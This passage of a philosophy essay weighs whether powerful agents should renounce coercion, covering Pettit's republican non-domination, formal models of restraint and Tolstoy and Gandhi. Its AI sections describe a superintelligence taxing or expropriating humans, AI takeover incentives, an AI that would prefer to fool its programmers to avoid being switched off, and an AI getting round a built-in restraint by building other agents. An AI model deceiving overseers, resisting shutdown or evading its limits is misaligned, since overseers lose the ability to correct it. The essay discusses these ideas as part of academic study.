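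Another defence appeals to people's moral standing, which Bruns (2021) considers more important than what might happen to them. If the raider takes the five villagers, he wrongs them, but it remains true that nobody may use them in that way. If morality allowed the neighbour to use the sister, all six would have a lower standing, because anyone could use any of them when doing so would spare enough others. This standing may be little comfort to a villager taken for forced labour. Bruns acknowledges that the view is puzzling, because caring about anything except the number of victims can seem wrong when five people are in danger.

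Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases the constraint on the relationship between an agent and the people she would wrong. The neighbour would be the sister's jailer, but the raider would be the one enslaving the villagers. This fits how most people think about responsibility, but it has trouble when all the victims would be the agent's own. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* considers an agent who can prevent herself from killing five people only by killing one. If her duty were to minimize her killings, she should kill the one. The paper rejects that conclusion and makes the constraint depend on time as well as on the agent. Rulers could easily face such a case. A ruler who ordered five arrests yesterday might be able to stop them today only by seizing a bystander, and on this view it would still be wrong for him to do so.

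The dispute also matters to onlookers, because they may have to decide whom to trust with power. Some defenders could say that the neighbour must spare the sister while everyone else should hope that it doesn't. If so, the public would have a reason to prefer leaders without scruples. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* argues that this position is mistaken, but the post is part of a larger argument that constraints trivialise killing. It challenges defenders to explain why anyone should prefer that five people die when one death would have saved them.

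These defences don't settle the matter, but none depends on the agent being weak, so someone who had good reason to accept a side constraint before gaining power still has that reason afterwards. The exception is a constraint that may be broken to avert a catastrophe, a possibility Nozick left open.

### The pacifist replies

Pacifists can also challenge the neighbour's estimate of the risk. Suppose it believes that each of its 100 prisoners had a 25% chance of becoming a raider, but the true figure is 15%. It has then coerced 100 people to save 75, which is more coercion than if it had done nothing. It will have trouble finding this out, because a man in a cell can't show that he would have stayed peaceful. Walzer remarks that politicians have, or pretend to have, a confidence in their own judgment that would be presumptuous in anyone. Very strong agents may also never meet the resistance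 that often makes weak ones reconsider their misjudgments.

To challenge the claim that states keep violence down, Atack cites the political theorist Douglas Lummis, who says that states killed more than 200 million people in the twentieth century. The figure shows that an agent with a near-monopoly on force can be a greater danger than the people it claims to restrain, though it can't show that states increased the total number of violent deaths, since nobody knows how many people would have died without them. Governments can also err by failing to use force, because one that would rather not get involved can easily persuade itself that reports of a massacre are exaggerated. So the risk of error is a reason to demand strong evidence before using force, but not to refuse to use it whatever the evidence.

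One exception may also lead to another. Weber observed that people who had just preached love against violence would call for one last violent deed to end all violence. He compared them to the officers who told German soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. Weber was describing the revolutionaries of his day and had not counted cases, but the Russian anarchists fit his description fairly well. Frazer and Hutchings describe in *Anarchist ambivalence* how Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin wanted a society without coercion and expected violence on the way there. Kropotkin thought assassination useless, yet he refused to condemn the killing of Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Bakunin welcomed civil war and predicted that common sense would keep it from becoming a slaughter. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta, who was no pacifist, warned that violence breeds a spirit of domination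 even when people use it for a good end. Leo Tolstoy, who rejected violence altogether, thought that good people would neither seek power nor keep it.

Walzer later tried to limit the exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he returned to the idea in 1977 with an appeal to "supreme emergency", in which a community faces imminent catastrophe, as Britain did when a Nazi victory seemed close. An agent with overwhelming power can't face such an emergency itself, because nobody can threaten it. It can only invoke emergencies that others face, and someone will nearly always be facing one.

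The most hopeful reply is that power also makes gentle methods easier. A weak neighbour with a rifle may have to choose between shooting the raider and doing nothing, but a strong one can warn the villagers, shelter them, offer the raider a better living, or build a wall that keeps him out of the village without confining him. So as an agent grows more powerful, it can stop more harms by force, but there may be fewer that it can stop only by force.

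These methods have drawbacks. Paying raiders may attract more of them, and moving the villagers to safety may mean giving up their land. A neighbour that feeds and shelters everyone also gains the same kind of power over them that the owner of the only spring had over the settlers. When force is unavoidable, a strong police force can often arrest a man whom a weaker one would have had to shoot, but an arrest is still coercion.

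## Whether unused power already wrongs those under it

Suppose a ruler with an invincible army keeps his principle of non-coercion for forty years. He threatens and imprisons nobody, and his subjects live as they please. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic, would say his subjects were unfree all that time because he dominated them.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of this view in *Republicanism* (1997) and revised it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He defines freedom as non-domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who considered a person free if he could make the ordinary choices of life without depending on anyone else's will, so a slave was unfree even if his master left him alone.

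Pettit defines domination in terms of interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do so. An agent dominates someone if it can interfere more or less at will and nothing outside it controls whether it does. This definition covers deception as well as coercion, so a ruler could keep a strict non-coercion principle and still interfere with his subjects by lying about their options.

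Not every power of this kind gives grounds for serious complaint. Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. His rough test is that people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

### The kindly master

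The standard example is a kindly master who lets his slave do whatever he wants. If freedom means non-interference, the slave is free as long as this lasts. Pettit says the slave is unfree because he does everything by his master's permission and would be wise to keep his master in a good mood.

Interference can also occur without domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates Pettit's point with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on terms he set.

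| Case | Free as non-interference? | Free as non-domination? |
|---|---|---|
| A cruel master gives orders all day | No | No |
| A kindly master leaves his slave alone | Yes | No |
| A friend withholds the key, as the drinker asked | No | Yes |
| A neighbour leaves you alone, and the law would stop him if he didn't | Yes | Yes |

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives a political version of the kindly master example. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which had taxed the American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes. The colonists still complained, because Parliament could bring the tax back whenever it liked.

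According to *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who defend non-interference, have questioned whether anyone needs the idea of domination to explain these harms. A theory of non-interference can count the risk that the slave's master will turn cruel as a loss of freedom. If that risk is 5% each year, the slave has a 64% chance of suffering cruelty within 20 years.

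But if the master is certain to keep his principle, the risk is zero and the two theories disagree. Pettit distinguishes between worrying that someone will probably interfere and objecting to being in that person's power. He thinks the objection remains however unlikely interference becomes.

### Why a principle is not a check

Pettit holds that only something outside a ruler's will can control his power, because even a ruler who thinks interference is wrong could still interfere out of malice or weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) notes an exception for disabling inner obstacles, such as a deep neurosis. A ruler who fainted whenever he tried to command his army would therefore dominate his subjects less than one who had sincerely renounced force, because the second could still change his mind.

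Republicans disagree about who or what must check power. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) mention the person under the power, other people who side with him, and well-designed legal limits. They agree with their critics that self-restraint, however virtuous, does not remove domination. So someone with overwhelming power cannot satisfy republicans just by refraining from using it.

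The ruler has still kept his promise not to coerce anyone. Whether he should be satisfied depends on why he made it. If he thought force was wrong, he has done what he set out to do. If he thought no one should have to live at another's mercy, his own position defeats the purpose of his principle, and he can honour it fully only by making it possible for others to stop him.

Pettit's test creates a difficulty here, because a subject who knew that the ruler would never interfere would have no reason to fear him and could apparently look him in the eye. The republican can reply that nobody knows this. The ruler's restraint was untested while he was weak, and forty good years don't show what he would do in a crisis or how his heir would behave. This is a good reason to want checks on real rulers, but it rests on the risk of interference, which a theory of non-interference can also take into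 account.

### Kolodny and the pecking order

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but misdescribed it. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of two others, the desire to be safe from invasion and the objection to social hierarchy. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argued that the objection to hierarchy, which he describes as a claim against being set beneath another person, better explains what is wrong with slavery and caste.

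On Kolodny's account, a difference in power makes one person inferior to another only if it shows in how they treat or regard each other. The stronger person might use or welcome the power, or the weaker might respond with fear or gratitude for being left alone. The hierarchy is also less objectionable if, for instance, it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to leave.

Pettit tests the idea that inferiority is the problem with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife. Pettit thinks Nora would have a complaint even if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted his power. If inferiority were the problem, he argues, that goodwill and regret would be enough, and the law could stay as it is.

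Pettit may excuse Torvald too easily. On Kolodny's account, submission alone makes someone inferior, so Nora's gratitude to Torvald could keep her inferior to him even if he hated his position. The subjects of a ruler with an invincible army can't leave, and they would find it hard to feel neither fear nor gratitude. Kolodny could therefore also object to the restrained ruler, though his objection would depend on how the subjects felt.

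Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about what might have happened in another possible world instead of what happens in this one. Pettit replies that a power is a fact about this world. A man who has the key to your house but never uses it already has power over you, because he can walk in tonight. A stranger would have to get a key before he had that power.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the power is bad in itself. Slavery can't settle the question because it involves cruelty, contempt and exploitation as well as power, and any of those three would be enough to condemn it. A better test is Kramer's gentle giant, who could crush everyone in the area but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. He threatens nobody and ranks above nobody. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. It is hard to say what he has done wrong, though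 the neighbours may reasonably wish he were less powerful.

### Simpson and the crowd

Simpson argues that non-domination is impossible for anyone who lives among other people. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No single master can overpower the slave, but any two together can. The slave is safe only as long as they stay benevolent, so he has the same reason to flatter them as a slave with one benevolent master.

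In a more realistic example, a Dalit man, whose group India's caste system treated as untouchable, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Villagers once killed Dalits for this, but suppose everyone in the village has since come to reject caste. The man now feels safe, but only because his neighbours' convictions have changed, and under Pettit's theory, convictions are not protection.

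Simpson's argument about government runs as follows:

1. People need protection from one another, and the state provides it.
2. The state could then dominate them, so the people together must be able to resist it.
3. A people strong enough to resist the state is strong enough to crush any one person.
4. Only the people's self-restraint prevents this, and self-restraint does not count.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of individuals has a power only if they are ready to act together. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park near people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them secretly wanted to attack her, they couldn't do it together unless each knew what the other wanted and they had an obvious way to coordinate. In a decent society, either would take a risk by asking the other. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the segregated American South dominated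 a black man who came in for coffee, because each knew that the others would help throw him out.

Similarly, citizens may be ready to resist a government that cancels elections but not ready to persecute a neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who share a plan for avoiding collisions but not for attacking cyclists.

The reply works well for strangers in a park, but less well for the three masters, who could reach an agreement in a minute. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might reasonably fear the masters, but say he fears that they will acquire a power they do not yet have. That distinction is weak when the slave has to flatter all three to stay safe. Simpson is also right that checks depend on people willing to enforce them.

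He concludes that people with strong enough inner restraints don't threaten anyone's freedom. His argument doesn't establish that the ruler's principle could make his subjects free, because it shows only that nobody can be externally protected against every possible crowd. That doesn't mean people should do without protection against one man who needs no accomplices. A crowd's members can also refuse to join in or warn the victim, while the ruler's restraint depends on one mind that his subjects can't inspect.

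### Power that cannot safely be given up

The republican argument seems to imply that the ruler should give up his power. But suppose only his brother could take command of the army, and the brother would use it to terrorise everyone. If the ruler resigned, he would no longer dominate anybody, but his subjects would be ruled by a cruel man instead of a kind one.

Someone who cares only about non-interference would compare how likely each person is to use force. If the ruler has a 2% chance of using it and his brother has a 90% chance, then on this view the ruler should keep the army and continue to refrain from force. He would have a duty to accept checks on his power only if they reduced the risk.

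Republicans would not tell the ruler to hand the army to his brother either. Lovett and Pettit accept that a kindly master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, though both masters dominate. They also want institutions that make non-domination as likely as possible, which suggests that the ruler should keep his power for now and use the time to divide it. Following Pettit's list of what a state must not be able to do, the ruler could let people leave, put independent courts in charge of applying the law equally, and give citizens elections and ways to challenge his decisions.

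These reforms achieve little if the ruler can dismiss the judges whenever they annoy him, because the courts then work by his permission. He would have to put the army under commanders who would refuse an unlawful order, so that he could no longer get his way by force. Until he does, he decides when the country is ready, and if he likes his position he can always find a reason to delay.

Kolodny's theory suggests changes to the relationship as well. The ruler should refuse gifts meant to placate him, avoid treating his power as a mark of rank, and answer to his subjects for how he uses it. Pettit notes, with surprise, that the theory also gives the weak a reason to cultivate indifference or defiance. That is a lot to expect of people facing an army, though a sincere ruler should welcome it. Simpson's emphasis on virtue would make the ruler's character and his heir's education more important.

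The gentle giant can't divide his strength or pass it on. Parents are in a similar position with small children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminist philosophers object to treating loving care as domination and would call power domination only when someone abuses it. Others reply that this would leave out women who avoid abuse only by constantly placating their husbands. Laws against abuse can reduce parents' domination without taking away their strength, but nobody can enforce a law against the giant. Pettit allows that a person can suffer domination without anyone being to blame, and that the complaint may be against a bystander who could put things right. If no such bystander exists, the neighbours' situation looks more like a misfortune than a wrong by the giant.

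A giant would be more open to criticism if he had chosen to become one. *Friendly AI will still be our master* applies this thought to superintelligent AI. It argues that even a benevolent system would dominate humanity ("The pets of kind owners are still pets"), and that this is a reason to stop research that might produce one. The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he says that losing some freedom need not be bad if the agent that reduces it wants people to have as much freedom as possible while it keeps the ability to interfere for the right reasons. People would have to identify such an agent before it gained overwhelming power, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

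## Formal models of when the strong restrain themselves

If the ruler with the invincible army wrote his principle of non-coercion into law, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes would say that nothing had changed. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. He concludes that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", since someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free.

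Even so, the ruler may not coerce anyone. He may find that coercion doesn't pay, or he may be able to bind himself to something besides his own will. He may also still want the law, since a sovereign has no reason to repeal a law that doesn't trouble him. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have developed models or arguments about each possibility. These show what follows from assumptions about an agent's aims and options, but they can't show how often real rulers meet those assumptions.

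### When restraint pays

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks how a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would treat people if it gave no weight to their welfare. In his model, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He starts with people in a strong position, then weakens that position step by step.

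At first, people can still punish the superintelligence. It chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, they choose whether to recover the zinc and impose a penalty. The superintelligence prefers unpunished theft to buying, and buying to punished theft. Suppose people lose 10 if they leave a theft unpunished. If they would lose only 4 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the superintelligence will buy the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the superintelligence will steal because it can predict this.

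Next, Thompson makes it too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. People who lose everything can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The superintelligence now has a reason to skim, which means taking part of the zinc and leaving enough that people stay. Suppose that taking everything gets it 100 in the first year and only 20 a year afterwards, because people have left, while skimming gets it 60 every year. Let δ be the value it places today on receiving 1 next year. Then:

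- skimming forever is worth 60 / (1 – δ)
- taking everything is worth 100 + 20δ / (1 – δ)

Skimming is worth more than taking everything whenever δ is above 0.5. A patient superintelligence with a δ of 0.9 values skimming at 600 and taking everything at 280, so it skims. One with a δ of 0.3 values skimming at about 86 and taking everything at about 109, so it takes everything.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. He draws on the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a dominant ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. Because the ruler can take whatever they make, anything that makes them poorer will eventually make him poorer too. If he takes everything, they have little reason to produce much the next year. The superintelligence therefore faces the same trade-off as before, except that people stop working instead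 of leaving, and a patient one will tax them instead of taking everything.

In the last case, the superintelligence has no long-term stake because it gets only one chance to take anything. It will steal all the zinc if people produce a lot, so they produce only what they need to live on. It can then steal what little there is, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If trade is worth 10 to the superintelligence and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay in advance as long as the wait reduces the value of the trade by no more than 40%.

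| Position of the people | What a patient superintelligence does | Does it coerce them? |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft at an acceptable cost | Trades | No |
| They can flee to a rival | Skims | Yes |
| They cannot flee | Taxes | Yes |
| It has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | No |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible penalties, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence cares little about the future. Overwhelming power meets the first two by definition, so only the superintelligence's patience can protect people. He expects it to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. That is plausible if its position is secure, but a superintelligence that expects to lose power next year has reason to take what it can now. Insecurity therefore makes robbery more attractive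 in Thompson's model, whereas it gave the Athenians a reason to spare Melos, since they might need mercy themselves one day.

### What self-interest leaves out

A superintelligence that taxes people takes some of their output by force instead of all of it. This is much better for them than starvation, but it is still coercion. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would feed his slaves, educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output over time, and he would avoid cruelty that lowered it. An owner whose slaves worked harder when frightened would have no such reason to be kind.

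In the last case, Thompson's payoffs give people their best outcome, the same as when they could punish theft, although he writes that they do worse at each step. This result depends on the superintelligence being able to steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but not threaten to kill them unless they work. With overwhelming power it could make that threat, and it would then have little reason to pay in advance.

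The model also assumes that people remain worth exploiting. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence were better than people at mining zinc, it would gain by leaving the mining to them if its computing power were worth more on other problems, such as designing nanomachines. But miners also use land and energy. If a miner produces 3 units of value a year while living on resources that the superintelligence could use to produce 5, the superintelligence gains more by taking the resources.

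The philosopher Adam Bales discusses this possibility in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He suggests that AI systems have a strong incentive to control people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are powerful enough to do so but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. An AI much more powerful than that might leave people alone because it had no use for them, but it would also have lost one reason not to harm them. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to stop harmful activities such as polluting, but it is hard to see what they could offer an agent that needs nothing from them.

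His model does improve the test for whether a powerful agent has principles. A patient ruler who could take 100 may take 60 a year because that is more profitable, so his restraint doesn't show that he has principles. An observer has to know not only that nobody could have punished him, but also what coercion would have earned him over the long run and whether he gave some of that up. A ruler who bought the zinc at the market price, when he could have taxed it without losing anything later, would pass this test.

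### Promising restraint in advance

The people in Thompson's model don't have to trust anyone, because they only have to work out what is in their own interest. Trust matters more when a country has not yet gained overwhelming power and others can still attack it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what could happen if the United States might use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes over all others and keep doing so. They stress that such a lead may be impossible. But fear of it could drive adversaries to start a preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear one, so the United States would benefit from convincing them that it would not "trample" them.

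Trampling here means using the advantage to threaten another country's survival. A promise not to trample others is much weaker than a non-coercion principle, because a state could keep it and still dictate its neighbours' trade policy. If this promise is hard to make believable, a promise not to coerce at all will be harder.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be too small to restrain it once it is far stronger. The type-shift problem is that the state's aims may have changed by then, because different people are in charge or the same people want different things.

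A small example, based on their model but with invented numbers, shows which promises might work. Country A may soon gain a decisive advantage, and country B must decide whether to attack first. If they fight now, each loses 10. If B waits and A uses its advantage against B, B loses 50. An aggressive A would gain 100 from this, while a restrained A would gain nothing. If B waits and A leaves it alone, both get 0. B doesn't know which kind of country A is and will attack unless A reassures it.

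| What A does to reassure B | Restrained A | Aggressive A, if it keeps its word | Aggressive A, if it breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 5 now (sunk cost) | –5 | –5 | 95 |
| Commits to spending 5 later, whatever happens (instalment cost) | –5 | –5 | 95 |
| Accepts a penalty of 40 for trampling B (tying hands) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Accepts a penalty of 120 for trampling B (tying hands) | 0 | 0 | –20 |
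| Deposits 120 and gets it back only if it leaves B alone (reducible cost) | 0 | 0 | –20 |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive A has more to gain from looking restrained. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 110 because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to trample B. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive country would therefore already have deterred the restrained one. Once A has paid, the payment has no effect on what it does next.

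Tying hands means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise, for instance by making the promise in public so that voters and other governments can hold A to it. In the example, this works if the penalty is at least 100. B can then safely wait, but it still doesn't know which kind of country A is, because both kinds would make and keep the promise. A's restraint would be as untested as a weak agent's. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive A so fears losing an unused lead that it would prefer a war now to keeping its word. If the penalty were large enough, this A would refuse to promise and so reveal which kind it is.

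Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit. Other governments usually hold a state to its word because they will deal with it again, but a state with a decisive advantage might hardly need them. Breaking its word would still carry some penalty, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a hated tyrant. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own.

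A deposit doesn't depend on anyone being angry. The United States might place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it trampled an adversary. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, it could attack the day after. One solution is to keep a large stock of AI chips in another country, where American companies could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them. But a deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A sufficiently strong state might also take its deposit back by force if it acted before the host could destroy the assets.

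In the example, the type-shift problem arises if B trusts A's present government completely but thinks a more aggressive one may replace it and trample B. B would lose 50 if trampled and 10 by going to war, so B will wait only if the chance of being trampled is at most 20%. If an aggressive government has a 3% chance of taking over each year and would then stay in power, the risk passes 20% in the eighth year. A penalty that deters any possible government would solve this problem too, but one calibrated to the present government might not.

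### Removing the option

The most ambitious approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes trampling difficult or impossible instead of discouraging it. The United States could build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to design them even when the government asks. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which the American engineer Eric Drexler called active shields.

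Such guarantees are meant to answer Hobbes's objection by putting the limit outside the state's own will. But a state that can build a limited system can usually build another without the limit. Adversaries would have to check the systems they knew about and also make sure there were no secret ones. Active shields would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, and the government would have an incentive to feed its own weapons false signs of an attack. No one knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, either.

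AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the limit on to the next. If this worked, the limit would last, but it could also preserve a mistake or a malicious rule. Less drastic steps include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Patell and Guest think any one of these would probably not be enough, but several together might reassure an adversary.

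The task is easier if B is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A will get it if so, and an 80% chance that A would then trample B. The risk to B is 24%, which is above the 20% limit, so B attacks. If modest reassurances reduce the chance of trampling from 80% to 60%, the risk falls to 18% and B waits. If B were certain that A would get the advantage, A would have to reduce the chance of trampling to 20%. B may also expect A's lead to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until B catches up.

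B's doubts make B easier to reassure, which helps avoid a war, but they don't make A any more restrained. If the advantage turns out to be real and A knows that it has won, the reassurances that kept B from attacking may not be enough to keep A from trampling B.

### Whether the principle would last

If nothing outside a powerful agent can hold it to its word, whether it keeps its word depends on whether it still wants to. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the formulas for how much they value different outcomes. He explained why in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose an arsonist tries to persuade a book-loving agent to take up burning books. The agent foresees that agreeing would lead it to burn books, which goes against its present values, so it refuses.

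In the same way, an agent that wants less coercion in the world should refuse to become more willing to coerce people. This reasoning applies however strong the agent is, but a stronger agent has more to lose from a change in its values because it could then do more damage. Unlike Thompson's superintelligence, an agent with this aim would also restrain itself when it could gain from coercion.

Omohundro's argument gives less protection to a side constraint than to a goal of minimising coercion. An agent that only refuses to coerce people can change its own values without breaking its rule, because the change coerces nobody. It needs a further reason to care how it will behave later. An agent that aims to minimise coercion already has that reason, but its goal can require it to coerce people, so the goal protects bystanders less reliably than the constraint does.

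A lasting value may also fail to restrain its holder. Omohundro considers designers who give an AI a revulsion against changing its own code, to stop it from improving itself. He expects the AI to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do the computations it can't do itself. An AI with a revulsion against coercing people might likewise build another agent to coerce them.

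Omohundro allows three exceptions to his argument. An agent might value having a particular utility function, or need the storage space its utility function takes up. The third exception, which matters most here, is that an agent might change its values to make a commitment believable. His example is an agent that acquires a real desire for revenge and shows this to its opponents to deter them. A peaceful agent in a dangerous world might therefore choose to become less peaceful.

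The same exception can also make an agent kinder. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that cares only about paperclips. While it is still weak, its programmers consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but it knows that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this too. It considers pretending to change its values but decides that they would be too likely to catch it. It therefore actually changes its values to include their welfare, and later humanity's, so that it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

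This resembles Gauthier's egoist, who chooses to become a cooperator and then stops checking whether cooperation is advantageous. It also suggests an answer to Hobbes. Nobody could stop the AI from changing back, so it is not bound, but its new values give it no reason to change. The AI has to adopt them while others can still threaten it and see enough of its values to detect a fake. Miller and colleagues note that the AI's first choice would have been to fool its programmers and keep its old values. People and governments can't display their values like this, so the story is less hopeful for them.

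### The pills

Omohundro's arsonist wants to change the agent's values completely. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the American writer Scott Alexander shows why small changes may be harder to resist. In his example, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He then accepts the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because the change seems harmless and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives.

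Gandhi then gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more, because he is confident that he would still be a pacifist with 95% of his reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of that reluctance, and he finds 90% acceptable. If each new Gandhi is comfortable with someone 5% more murderous than himself, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

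An observer might notice no change in Gandhi's behavior for a long time. Suppose he starts with an aversion to violence of 30, each pill removes 0.3, and he could gain 10 by attacking someone. After 66 pills his aversion is 10.2, and he behaves as he always has. The 67th lowers it to 9.9, and he attacks. Each of the earlier pills contributed as much to the attack as the last one.

Gandhi reasons at each step much as Omohundro's agent does, judging the next pill by the values he has now. By those values, he should take the first pill if the money will save more lives than the small change puts at risk. An agent protects its values because changing them usually makes them less likely to be fulfilled, but a large enough payment for a small enough change can be an exception. Gandhi overlooks how his later selves will choose. If he foresaw the whole sequence, he would refuse the first pill or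 find a way to stop at the fifth.

A principle is more likely to last if its holder can predict how each compromise will affect the next. An AI that understood its own workings in detail might be good at this. A human ruler who bans one newspaper to prevent a riot may save lives but not notice that he is now slightly more willing to ban the next one. Experiments are needed to test whether power changes people in this way.

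Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and give himself a strong reason not to pass it. He could swear to take only five pills, though after the fifth he will want to move the limit to ten. If he doesn't trust his oath, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. This is a better safeguard than the oath, as long as Gandhi is not strong enough to take the possessions back.

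## Leaders who refused state power or gave it up

Someone who fears what power would do to him can avoid the danger by never taking it. In *The Kingdom of God is Within You* (1894), the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that he thought good people had no other choice. To seize or keep power, they would have to love it, and he associated that love with pride, cunning and cruelty.

Tolstoy also argued that ruling means using force, and that using force means doing to other people what you would not want them to do to you. He counted people as good only if they did not resist evil by force, so his conclusion that good people do not rule is true almost by definition. A ruler with a police force could never qualify as good, however gently he ruled. Tolstoy's claim about loving power is easier to test against evidence, and it has obvious exceptions, such as people who inherit a throne they never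 wanted.

Defenders of the state objected that if good people gave up power, the wicked would take it. Tolstoy answered that the wicked already had it, so the total amount of violence could not increase. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that power softens the people who hold it. He thought they get what they wanted, find it empty, and become too gentle to keep their position, so crueller people push them out. On that account, violence should get worse for a while each time a softened ruler leaves, even if each new group starts out a little less brutal than the last.

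Tolstoy's advice to withdraw would also help make his description of rulers true. Suppose ten people are equally likely to become king, and four of them would never use force for their own benefit. The chance of getting a king who would is 60%. If three of the four take Tolstoy's advice, the chance rises to 86%.

Tolstoy named the emperor Charles V and the tsars Ivan IV (the Terrible) and Alexander I as examples of rulers who saw the emptiness of power and renounced it. Only Charles fits well. He abdicated in 1555–56 and left Spain and the Netherlands to his son Philip II, who spent decades fighting Dutch rebels. Ivan threatened to abdicate in 1564, then came back on condition that he could punish traitors as he pleased. Alexander died on the throne, although according to legend he faked his death and became a hermit.

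Tolstoy was never offered state power, but he owned land and disliked being a landlord. In 1892 he divided his estates among his wife and children, who became the peasants' new landlords.

### What Gandhi meant by strength

Mohandas Gandhi read Tolstoy's book in 1894, when he was a 25-year-old lawyer in South Africa. According to Green's *The Origins of Non-violence*, Gandhi wrote in his autobiography that the book had overwhelmed him. He later led a mass movement, so he had to worry about whether followers who renounced force while they were weak really meant it, a problem Tolstoy could mostly ignore.

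In 1919, troops under General Reginald Dyer killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar, and many Indians wanted Dyer punished. Gandhi preferred to forgive, but in August 1920 he wrote in *The Doctrine of the Sword* that "abstinence is forgiveness only when there is the power to punish", and that a mouse does not forgive the cat that tears it to pieces.

Gandhi said that strength comes from the will and has little to do with physical capacity, so this is not the test that overwhelming power would provide. A hundred thousand Englishmen could not frighten 300 million Indians who had stopped being afraid of them. By this standard an unarmed prisoner can be strong, and can show it by refusing to hate his jailers. His courage under threat doesn't show how he would behave if he ran the prison and nobody threatened him, and a brave man might behave badly in that position.

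Gandhi did not hold the absolute form of the non-coercion principle either. He would advise violence if the only choice was between cowardice and violence. His eldest son asked what he should have done if he had been there when attackers nearly killed Gandhi in 1908. Gandhi answered that his son should have defended him, by force if necessary. *Critique of Nonviolent Politics* (Ryan 2002) counts Gandhi's recruiting of Indian soldiers for Britain in the First World War as one of the times he broke his own principle, but Gandhi cited his part in that war as an application of his view about cowardice.

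He admitted in the same essay that India was taking up non-cooperation out of weakness. He hoped it would work anyway if enough people practised it.

### The state and the paintings

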